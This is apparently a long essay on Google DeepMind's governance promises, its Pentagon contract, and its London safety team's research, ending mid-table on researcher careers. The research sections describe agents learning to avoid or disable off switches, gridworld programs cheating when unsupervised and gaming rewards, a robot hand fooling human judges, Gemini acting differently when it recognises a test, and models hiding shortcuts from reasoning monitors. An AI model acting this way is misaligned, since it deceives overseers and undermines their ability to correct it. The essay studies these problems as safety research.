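The ban on military use is the best-documented condition. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that under the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner resigned as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind over its military work, so he is not a neutral witness. But when Perrigo put it to Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025) that he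 had signed a contract with such a ban, Hassabis defended Google's later change of policy and did not dispute that the ban had existed. The wording he remembers is broad enough to rule out a translation tool for an army as well as a guidance system for a missile.

The press reported the ethics board's existence at the time of the sale, but little else about it was public. The following month, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind was so worried about. They could not tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction. Legg, at least, had extinction in mind, though Suleyman pushed hardest for the board.

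The most ambitious reported term was a written agreement that would put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an ethics board, according to Hodson's anonymous sources. Neither company has confirmed this, and it is hard to say how effective such a clause would be, because somebody would have to decide that a system counted as AGI before the board could take charge of it. Hassabis told Perrigo that other people had watered down the definition, and that his own test was whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. If the agreement used a test that demanding, Google could sell very powerful systems for years before the board had any control over them.

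### One meeting and a new rival

DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. There is no public record of a second meeting. About four months after the August meeting, Musk, who had hosted it, founded OpenAI with a group of AI researchers. OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, had much the same goal as DeepMind and was its main competitor.

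The August 2015 meeting may have hurried Musk into helping to found OpenAI, but he probably didn't need it. He had tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it, so he was uneasy about Google's ownership well before the meeting. He was still uneasy after OpenAI was founded, and in 2016 he wrote to its leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Musk himself explains OpenAI's origin differently. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that it would not exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that Page meant Musk cared more about human beings than about an AI that might have feelings. Musk has told this story often, and it suited his case, which presented OpenAI as an effort to keep AI away from people who wanted to profit from it.

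The episode points to a difficulty with any board of this kind. Outside members have to understand AI well enough to challenge the company, but in 2015 the people who did were often investors or researchers with AI plans of their own. The company therefore risked briefing a competitor if it told members enough to do their job.

OpenAI also recruited from DeepMind. Former DeepMind employees say that some of those who left thought a non-profit would be a safer place to develop AI than a for-profit company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. To that extent, the weakness of the 2014 terms helped San Francisco draw researchers from London. A board with clear power might have kept a few of them in Britain, though OpenAI had other attractions, including the chance to start something new.

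### The attempt to leave Google

Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, and Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the new group. From 2016 to 2019 the two sides negotiated over a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If a simple majority decided, each side would have needed two of the independents to win a dispute. Google could then have been outvoted on technology it had paid for, but so could DeepMind's founders, which suggests that the founders wanted more than personal control.

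In 2017 Hassabis and other DeepMind leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that the company planned to break away from Google. The plan relied on $5 billion in outside pledges. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion of it. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go.

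In 2018 the negotiators got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal. It provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, the $5 billion in pledges would have lasted a little over three years, even if every backer had paid in full. The pledges were therefore more useful as a threat than as funding for AGI, and Google could work out how soon they would run out.

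The term sheet never became a contract. Alphabet's executives, including its finance chief, Ruth Porat, thought AI was too strategically important to give up. They also objected that Google was DeepMind's only customer. Alphabet did let its self-driving car unit become a separate company, but that business could expect to sell to the public and to other firms. DeepMind's later accounts support the objection. It reported more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of the group.

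These were good commercial reasons. Google would have been paying for research that a board could stop it from using, and a DeepMind with other backers might have ended up working for a competitor. The founders had sold their shares, so their main leverage was the threat that they and their staff would resign. Google also had the computers they needed, which they would have had to give up or rent if they left.

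Independence might not have made DeepMind safer. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is consumed with being the person who brings AI to the world, and that this distorts DeepMind's mission. An independent DeepMind under the same leader would still have raced OpenAI, with less money and more pressure to raise it.

In May 2021 The Verge summarised a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson on the failed negotiations. Olson wrote that a separate ethics board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. The founders had wanted three independent members who could outvote Google. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had explored various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

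### How the military ban ended

The promise about military use outlasted the board, but Google and DeepMind narrowed it before Google dropped it. Turner quotes the 2014 and 2018 wording, and Hassabis described the 2025 version to Perrigo.

| Year | Commitment | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Terms of the sale, as Hassabis recalls them | Any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
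| 2018 | Public pledge by DeepMind, its founders and others | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms |
| 2025 | Google's revised AI Principles | No particular military use, though benefits must substantially outweigh harms and Google must respect international law and human rights |

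Google's 2018 principles allowed military work that did not involve weapons, which the 2014 promise had ruled out, but they covered the whole company. In his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner writes that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. He credits them to pressure from employees rather than to the terms of the DeepMind sale.

The 2014 promise may have stopped having any effect before anyone announced its end. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its American AI research group, which would have made it hard to say which technology had come "out of DeepMind". By April 2025, according to Perrigo, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

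On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-authored the post announcing that Google had revised its principles. His two main reasons, given in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), were that capable AI models were now widely available, including Chinese and open-source ones, and that "Western democratic values" were under threat. He thought Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely able to, for example in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but said some countries were building them anyway.

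The argument that armies can get AI models elsewhere is weaker than it sounds. Google's refusal protects few people if those models are good enough, but in that case its help adds little, and when Google's models are better than the free ones, refusing does matter. Hassabis partly accepted this when he told Perrigo that Google's specialised work would focus on areas where it was the best in the world. The argument about democracy is stronger, but it supports helping with defence, and Google could have made an exception for that without removing the bans on weapons and surveillance.

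Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms. Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Google may well have always weighed benefits against harms, but in 2018 it also ruled out some uses regardless of the balance, and Turner is right that removing those exclusions was a change.

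### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. American law permits some autonomous weapons and some kinds of mass surveillance, so a company that agreed would have no contractual way to refuse those uses. Anthropic, a rival AI company, would not agree, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

Turner tried to keep Google from agreeing. About 250 colleagues signed a petition he organised asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise on such contracts. Two of its seven members would come from Google's cloud business, and it could only give private advice and delay a contract by up to ten days. But if management overruled it, the company's AI staff would be told in a yearly report. Turner was trying to make broken commitments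 visible inside the company, which was much less than the founders had sought in the talks with Alphabet.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Google signed the Pentagon contract on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports. According to Turner, the contract says only that the models "should not" serve certain purposes, which does not bind the Pentagon. He considers the terms weaker than those OpenAI had accepted.

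The employees' pressure had some effect. In March, Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, in a passage Turner reprints, reported that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, because they remembered that it had dropped a military contract after protests in 2018. Those protests still had some influence eight years later, but only enough to delay an agreement. Turner also notes that Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which supports Hassabis's claim that Google has people and committees who take these decisions seriously. But a review can only stop a use that Google knows about, and the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google what it does with a model on a classified network.

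DeepMind's London staff sought to unionise in May, within weeks of the agreement. A union could give them some protection when they object to management's decisions, but it would be a weak replacement for the 2014 promise. A union recognised under British law can make an employer bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers.

Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security, also resigned over the contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, left in August. Turner thinks Dean honoured the pledge by leaving, but says no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. Google had other troubles that summer, including late models and losing researchers to competitors, so the resignations can't all count as protests.

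### A seat at the table

Hassabis concluded from the failed negotiations that governance structures do not secure safety. He told his biographer, in remarks Turner quotes, that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", so that it would not depend on anyone's good character. He later worked to build trust with Google's leaders instead. He thought that at a critical moment a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing", and he preferred to help decide safety questions himself as they arose.

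There is decent evidence for Hassabis's view of boards. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was back within days. Turner's own account also supports Hassabis. Turner asked some of the best-known critics of dangerous AI to speak up during the Pentagon dispute, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons. Russell agreed on stage to seek a statement from the association he chairs, but neither the statement nor a promised poll of members appeared. Independent board members might well have come from the same group of critics.

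Turner answers that an insider faces the same pressure with worse incentives. An executive owns shares, likes colleagues and has a self-image tied to the company, and nobody outside can see what the executive argued for. Turner also notes that Hassabis came to distrust boards only after Pichai had refused him one. Above all, Turner asks what having an insider has achieved, since the Pentagon contract contains no binding concession to the employees who objected.

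That last point is hard to answer, but it doesn't settle the matter. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and successful private influence leaves little trace. But the contract was the most important test of the 2014 promise so far, and Hassabis's position produced no visible result. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls the outcome "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like it would not happen.

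Unlike a contract or a board, personal trust also depends on who holds the job. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), so he still has a voice at Google. But a successor now runs the laboratory and does not automatically inherit whatever understanding Hassabis had built up with Pichai.

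Hassabis still supports some outside control. Three weeks before stepping down, he called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). This is compatible with his doubts about company boards, since a government can compel a company in ways that a board of invited outsiders mostly can't. Turner also ends by asking for legislation, and the two disagree mainly about what a company should do in the meantime.

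### Money and freedom for research

The broken promises don't show that British safety research suffered. A laboratory can do excellent safety research while its owner sells the same models to an army, and a laboratory that could veto every weapons contract might still have no money for safety research.

The reported 2014 terms did not include a budget for safety research, a minimum number of posts or a right to publish. The 2018 term sheet included funding for DeepMind as a whole, but it never took effect. If the safety conditions protected research, they must have done so indirectly.

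DeepMind's researchers still had a lot of money and, for several years, considerable freedom. Hassabis said in a 2024 documentary that the sale had allowed the company to "run independently, in London", doing pure research instead of products. DeepMind's British filings show that it has used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses. It made its first known safety hires after the sale.

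The order of events is rough evidence that the safety conditions did not sustain DeepMind's safety research. If they had been protecting the research, it should have shrunk as they failed. The board apparently stopped meeting after 2015, and the attempt at independence had failed by 2021, yet DeepMind was still paying people to work on safety in 2026, Turner among them. The funding more likely continued because Google wanted to keep Hassabis and his staff, and because a safety team costs little compared with a budget of billions. Google also needs models that do what its customers ask, so some safety research is commercially useful.

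The conditions may have mattered more in the first year or two. The ethics board probably made it easier for researchers who feared AI to join DeepMind, just as some people later preferred a non-profit, but there is little direct testimony that it did. The board also gave newspapers a reason to discuss whether AI could be dangerous. Google had paid about £400 million for a company whose founders wanted safeguards, and that must have made Legg's "fringe" subject look a little less eccentric, in Britain and elsewhere.

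Hassabis's insistence on staying in London, though not a safety condition, probably did more for British research than either promise, because it determined where Google would fund researchers.

The military dispute could still do damage in Britain. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" while many senior people were leaving, and safety-minded researchers are probably more likely than most to object to such contracts. Turner's resignation is poor evidence of a British loss. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to explain his proposal, so his post was apparently in California. The union bid is better evidence of discontent in London, but it also suggests that some staff there would rather bargain with Google than leave.

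## What did DeepMind's London safety team contribute?

DeepMind's safety researchers helped develop the method companies later used to train chatbots, and they turned several vague worries about AI into problems a programmer could test. A university could have done most of their early work if it had been willing to fund it. Their recent work depends much more on Google's models and computers. London is now only one of the team's two main bases.

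### Start, size and location

In November 2016 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group. The reporter could not find out when the group had formed. Some safety research at the company predated these hires. On 1 June 2016 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published *New paper safely interruptible agents*, a notice announcing a paper on interrupting AI systems. The paper's first author, Laurent Orseau, worked at DeepMind. This paper alone does not establish that a team existed, but the team's members also give 2016 as its first year, six years after the company's founding and two years after its sale to Google.

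The team's size is easier to trace from 2023. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team's own summary from August 2024, reports growth of 39 per cent in 2023 and another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. In the discussion below it, a team member put the total at 30 to 50, depending on whom one counts, excluding staff who work on present-day safety. These figures imply roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The team's posts from July 2026 contain no newer total.

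DeepMind has not published how many of these people work in London. Orseau gave a London office address in 2016, and a reader discussing an earlier recruitment post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, assumed the jobs were in central London. By early 2025 the team was also recruiting in San Francisco and Mountain View. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that most people will be most productive in San Francisco or London, and Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertised a London post the same month. If half of the 2024 team worked in London, the London group would have had 15 to 25 people, which is small for a technology company but many times the two technical researchers FHI had in 2012.

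### Interrupting a machine that learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, the paper that MIRI announced, was a collaboration between London and Oxford. In it, Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In their example, a robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes indoors. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors because its trips outside often earn nothing. A more capable machine might learn to disable the off switch.

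Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many programs store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ. After every step the program receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target. Two standard rules differ only in the target:

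- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

In Q-learning, "max" picks the best action available in the new state, whatever the program does next, while in Sarsa, a′ is the action the program takes next, even if a person forced it.

An example from the paper's proof, with γ set to 0.5, shows why this matters. A program can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, totalling 1.8. Or it can go to a second state and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2, so going is better. But in the second state a person interrupts the program half the time and forces an action that earns nothing. Suppose the program's estimates are already 2 for carrying on there and 1 for the forced action, which is half of the 2 it can earn afterwards. It earned 1 by going, so the target for "go" is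 1 plus half the value of what comes next.

| Rule | Target if nobody interrupts | Target if a person interrupts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Q-learning's estimate for going is still 2, above the 1.8 for staying. Sarsa's average drops to 1.75, and further interruptions would lower it again, so the program learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proposed that when a person interrupts, Sarsa should update its estimate using an action it would choose itself, instead of the one the person forced. They proved that with this change Sarsa eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, which is roughly what they mean by "safely interruptible".

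Armstrong's earlier work on utility indifference changed an AI's goals. The new method overrides the program's behaviour and leaves its rewards alone, so nobody has to read the machine's goals. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent related to AIXI, the theoretical machine in Legg's thesis. Legg had hoped that such theory would help with safety, and it helped a little here. Nobody can build this agent, but the proof is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off.

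The proofs also require the button to fail sometimes, though less and less often, because a program that always obeyed it might never explore enough to learn its task. For the idealised agent, the chance that it obeys at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps, a high failure rate for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all programs that adjust their behaviour directly, without a table of values, could be made safe so easily. Companies later trained chatbots mostly with methods of that kind.

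### Rewards from human judgement

Interruptions matter less if the machine is trying to do the right thing, but writing down a reward is hard even for simple tasks. A programmer can reward a program for winning points in a game, but would struggle to define a clean table in terms of a robot's sensors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge the machine's behaviour instead. Three of the six authors, including Leike and Legg, worked at DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the first author, and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in San Francisco.

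People can't score everything a program does, because training may take thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network to predict what people would like. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The second network assigns a reward to each moment, and adding these up gives totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. The model assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

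e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it gives to the choices people made. Meanwhile, the program practises earning the predicted reward, and this practice produces new clips for people to compare. The researchers trained three reward networks at once, asked people about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, and allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answered at random.

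The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, while practising for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which credits the work jointly to "DeepMind's safety team", reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, which produced a much less elegant flip. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves.

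The standard tasks are better evidence, because the researchers could check the result against a true score that the program never saw. On simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method beat a standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

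The failures were also informative. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies never ended. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the people watching rewarded it. The researchers added visual cues to help them judge depth, but this addressed only one trick, and a more capable system could find others that its judges don't notice.

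Companies later applied the same idea to chatbots under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to a question, a reward network learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with a high predicted reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. By 2026 the method was so common that Google's advertisement for the London post listed it as an example of experience with training large models.

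This is probably the most influential research the London team took part in, but the team shares the credit. Other researchers had already trained programs from human comparisons on much simpler tasks, and the podcast 80,000 Hours describes Christiano as a co-inventor of RLHF. OpenAI had the staff to attempt the project alone, so DeepMind's part looks like a contributing cause rather than a necessary one. The method also worked against safety, because it made chatbots much more useful and therefore easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success set off the competition that Hassabis called wartime.

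### Testing for safety in small worlds

The team next built a set of tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents nine small environments, on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares, in which a program moves one square at a time. In each environment the program receives a reward, and a second score, hidden from the program, measures how well it does what the designers actually want. All three recruits from the previous year were among the paper's eight authors.

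Five of the environments, shown in the first five rows of the table, present specification problems, in which the two scores differ and a program can earn a high reward while behaving badly. The other four present robustness problems, in which the scores are identical but something makes the reward hard to earn reliably. Leike and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning programs, A2C, which learns from the behaviour it follows, and Rainbow, an elaborate extension of Q-learning.

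| Environment | Desired behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Leave alone a button that disables interruptions | A2C used the button, Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | Reach the goal without getting a box stuck | Both ignored the box |
| Absent supervisor | Avoid a forbidden short cut even when nobody is there to punish it | Both took the short cut when unsupervised |
| Boat race | Sail round a track | Both went back and forth for points |
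| Tomato watering | Keep the plants watered | Both used a bucket that made every plant look watered |
| Whisky and gold | Avoid a drink that makes later moves mostly random | Rainbow drank it, but a version using Sarsa learned not to |
| Lava world | Cross safely after the bridge moves by one square | Both failed, sometimes by running straight into the lava |
| Friend or foe | Find a reward placed by a friend, an enemy or chance | A2C did well throughout, but Rainbow eventually did badly against the enemy |
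| Island | Reach the goal without touching water, even while learning | Both learned the route, after entering the water more than 100 times |

The lava result shows how much a small change in the environment can lower a program's score. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, minus one for each step, and the programs had learned the route in training. After the bridge moved by one square, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5.

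The whisky result complicates the earlier work on interruptions. Q-learning is safe to interrupt because it values each action as though the program will choose perfectly afterwards. After drinking the whisky, the program moves at random nine times in ten, but Q-learning still values the drink as though the program will walk straight to the gold. Sarsa learns from the random moves and avoids the drink. Since the property that makes Q-learning safe to interrupt also leads it to choose the whisky, researchers can't make a program safe just by choosing the right learning rule.

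Nobody told the programs about the hidden score in the specification problems, and Leike and colleagues accept that failure was to be expected. This may seem unfair, but they reply that real designers often leave out things they care about, and that a program has no incentive to correct a faulty reward from which it benefits. It does have an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, because doing so would increase its reward, so they suggest that specification deserves higher priority. The argument is good, but it means that the experiments confirmed something the researchers already knew. The environments were more useful as a shared test that others could download to try out a proposed remedy, although passing it would show only that a program could handle nine toy worlds.

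At least one of the toy problems has since appeared in Google's Gemini. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the test as a measure of its strategic skill. The gridworld programs showed the opposite pattern, cheating when unobserved, but in both cases behaviour under observation was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

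### Work on large models

The team now works mostly on large language models like Gemini. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in 2025, is the team's broadest account of its approach. The paper divides the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI that pursues aims its designers did not intend), honest mistakes, and harms that arise from many people and systems interacting. It concentrates on the first two. The paper is a plan rather than a finding, and the team uses it to choose projects. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a directory of safety research, lists 30 authors for the paper, including Krakovna, Legg and Tom Everitt from the gridworlds paper.

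The team also worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a network's internal features. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. In 2024 the team released autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's smaller models so that academics could use them.

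In 2025 the team reported mostly negative results from trying to use the tool for practical tasks. It moved most of its effort to other methods, including probes, which are simpler detectors trained to find one chosen thing in a model's internal activity. Shah and Farquhar say this work helped put protections against misuse into Google's products. Publishing the negative results was useful in itself, since other groups were working on the same tool and failed experiments often go unpublished.

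The team also worked on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Shah and Farquhar argue that this text is often an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, but that a model must use it on hard ones. A monitor that reads the text could then catch a model planning something complicated and harmful. Many researchers had dismissed the text as unreliable, and the team believes it moved the field towards Shah and Farquhar's view. That is plausible, but the team is judging its own influence.

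Developers could make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training on it. If they penalised a model for writing about a shortcut, it might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Farquhar and Shah say the team therefore studied when such training is risky and when it isn't, rather than only demonstrating that it can go wrong.

### What needed DeepMind?

None of the three early papers needed a large company's computers. Orseau and Armstrong wrote proofs, and Armstrong worked at Oxford. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), from the Swiss university EPFL, extended their definition to groups of learning programs within a year. The gridworld programs used networks with two layers of 100 units each, which an ordinary computer can train.

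The work on human preferences cost more, but still little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Two hundred runs would have cost $5,000 in computing, which most university departments could have afforded.

DeepMind's expertise in reinforcement learning was harder to replace. Leike and colleagues found that their programs needed a good deal of tuning even to earn the visible reward. DeepMind researchers had developed the algorithm behind A2C and had released Rainbow only a month before the gridworlds paper. Leike and colleagues thank Rainbow's lead developer for feedback. A university group could have read the same publications, but would probably have taken longer to get the programs working. The ideas, by contrast, came from across the small field. Toby Ord in Oxford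 suggested the tomato environment, and researchers at MIRI helped design the absent supervisor.

DeepMind mainly supplied jobs in those years. FHI had started with a handful of researchers, and few universities would have hired several people to study the safety of AGI. A donor could have paid for the same research in Oxford or Cambridge, but would have found it hard to match both the salaries and the colleagues at DeepMind.

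Legg's case for doing safety research inside an AGI company fits the team's recent work on large models much better than its first papers. Only a company with a leading model can test safeguards on it before release, measure its dangerous abilities without restrictions, or see what happens when training goes wrong. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told the podcaster Wiblin in 2026 that a production model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly upset others. An outsider could hardly learn this from published papers.

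Even now, some of the team's work doesn't have to happen inside Google. Farquhar and Shah say the team often has ideas that gain little from being pursued in a leading laboratory, and that outsiders may carry them out better. Team members advised more than 70 outside projects in the two years to July 2026. Farquhar and Shah also think much of the team's recent work might not have happened without it, but this claim rests on the team's priorities as well as its access. The team prefers questions about future, more capable systems, which other groups could also have chosen to study.

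### Does the team make DeepMind look safer than it is?

A good safety team could do harm by persuading people that its employer is careful. One critic, writing on a forum for AI safety researchers, called this the biggest risk of joining DeepMind's team. The critic argued that as the team grew, more people would believe that DeepMind's AI development would be safe. The critic thought this belief was very far from the truth, but expected the team's effect on it to be fairly small and still considered the team a good place to work.

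A second commenter worried more about the people building and funding the AI than about the public. Researchers trying to reach AGI might take more risks if they believed that colleagues were dealing with the danger, as drivers do on a road with guardrails. This version of the criticism is more serious because it could be true even if everyone involved is sincere.

In its published reply, the team mostly argues that AI companies don't fund safety research to improve their image, discourage regulation or attract staff. DeepMind's founders took an interest in AI safety in 2010, when being associated with it was likely to hurt a young company. Google has funded the team since 2016, and researchers and computing power are expensive. In early 2025 Shah was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, the field's best-known funder, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this one team.

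The founders' early interest is good evidence about the founders but weaker evidence about Google, which bought the company later and let the other safety promises lapse. The spending is better evidence that Google values the research. Neither point rebuts the guardrail argument, since an expensive and sincere team may reassure people more than a token one.

The team also points to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting dangerous abilities in Google's models and responding to them. Its members had to win support across a very large company, where people could have ignored them if Google didn't care. But in its 2024 summary, the team accepts the criticism that the framework's first version contained no commitments. It replies that the science was young and that what matters is whether the work gets done, and cites its tests on Gemini 1.5. That reply is reasonable, but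 outsiders still have to take the company's word. Later versions of the framework set out more clearly what protections Google should apply at each level of danger. A public example of the team stopping or delaying a model would be more persuasive, and Shah and Farquhar's summary of two years' work doesn't mention one.

Critics could also point out that Shah, the team's leader, told Wiblin there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. A company racing to build AGI would presumably rather employ someone who thinks this than someone who expects disaster. But that doesn't make Shah wrong, and the team still asks recruits to accept that AGI might come soon and might threaten humanity's existence.

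On balance, the research seems worth the risk of false reassurance, mainly because DeepMind would almost certainly keep building AGI without the team. The work on human preferences is the hardest to justify because it itself helped speed up the race.

DeepMind also lent credibility to safety research. Orseau presented his work with Armstrong on interruptions at one of the main machine-learning conferences in June 2016, only five years after Legg had called the subject fringe. A paper on off switches from an Oxford philosophy institute alone would probably have had fewer readers there.

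## How did researchers move between DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge?

Of the three safety researchers DeepMind hired in 2016, Jan Leike had just taken a post at Oxford, Pedro Ortega had a doctorate from Cambridge, and Victoria Krakovna had trained at Harvard. Over the next decade DeepMind hired steadily from Oxford and Cambridge, but few people left DeepMind for either university. Some of its recruits later left for American competitors.

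### The recruits of 2016

Leike spent only a few months on FHI's staff. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced in its summer update that it had hired him as a machine-learning research fellow. By November he was at DeepMind, though he remained an FHI research associate.

DeepMind could probably have found Leike without the Future of Humanity Institute's help. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University and won a best student paper award in 2016, according to the institute's annual review for that year. His co-authors included Laurent Orseau, who already worked at DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's thesis. Their paper studied Thompson sampling, in which a program picks a theory of its surroundings at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if that theory were true. Legg had worked on similar questions, so he had good reason to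 know of Leike.

Krakovna is the clearest example of a safety researcher whom DeepMind brought to Britain. She had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with existential risk, with the physicist Max Tegmark and the DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn. According to Business Insider, she had also been an engineer at Google. Ortega is harder to classify because it is clear where he did his doctorate but not where he was working when DeepMind hired him.

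### Fourteen careers

The table lists eleven more people whose public biographies connect DeepMind with Oxford or Cambridge. Most work on safety, governance or ethics. The last four work on AI more generally and are included for comparison.

| Name | Training or earlier post | Moves | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Doctorate, Australian National University | FHI, 2016; DeepMind, 2016, for about four years; then OpenAI and Anthropic | Technical safety |
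| Pedro Ortega | Doctorate, Cambridge | DeepMind by November 2016 | Technical safety |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate, Harvard | Google; DeepMind, 2016 | Technical safety |
| Richard Ngo | Oxford, 2014–17; Cambridge, 2017–18 | FHI intern, 2018; DeepMind, 2018–20; Cambridge again; OpenAI, 2021; now independent | Technical safety, then governance |
| Allan Dafoe | Taught at Yale | Oxford, 2017; later DeepMind | Governance |
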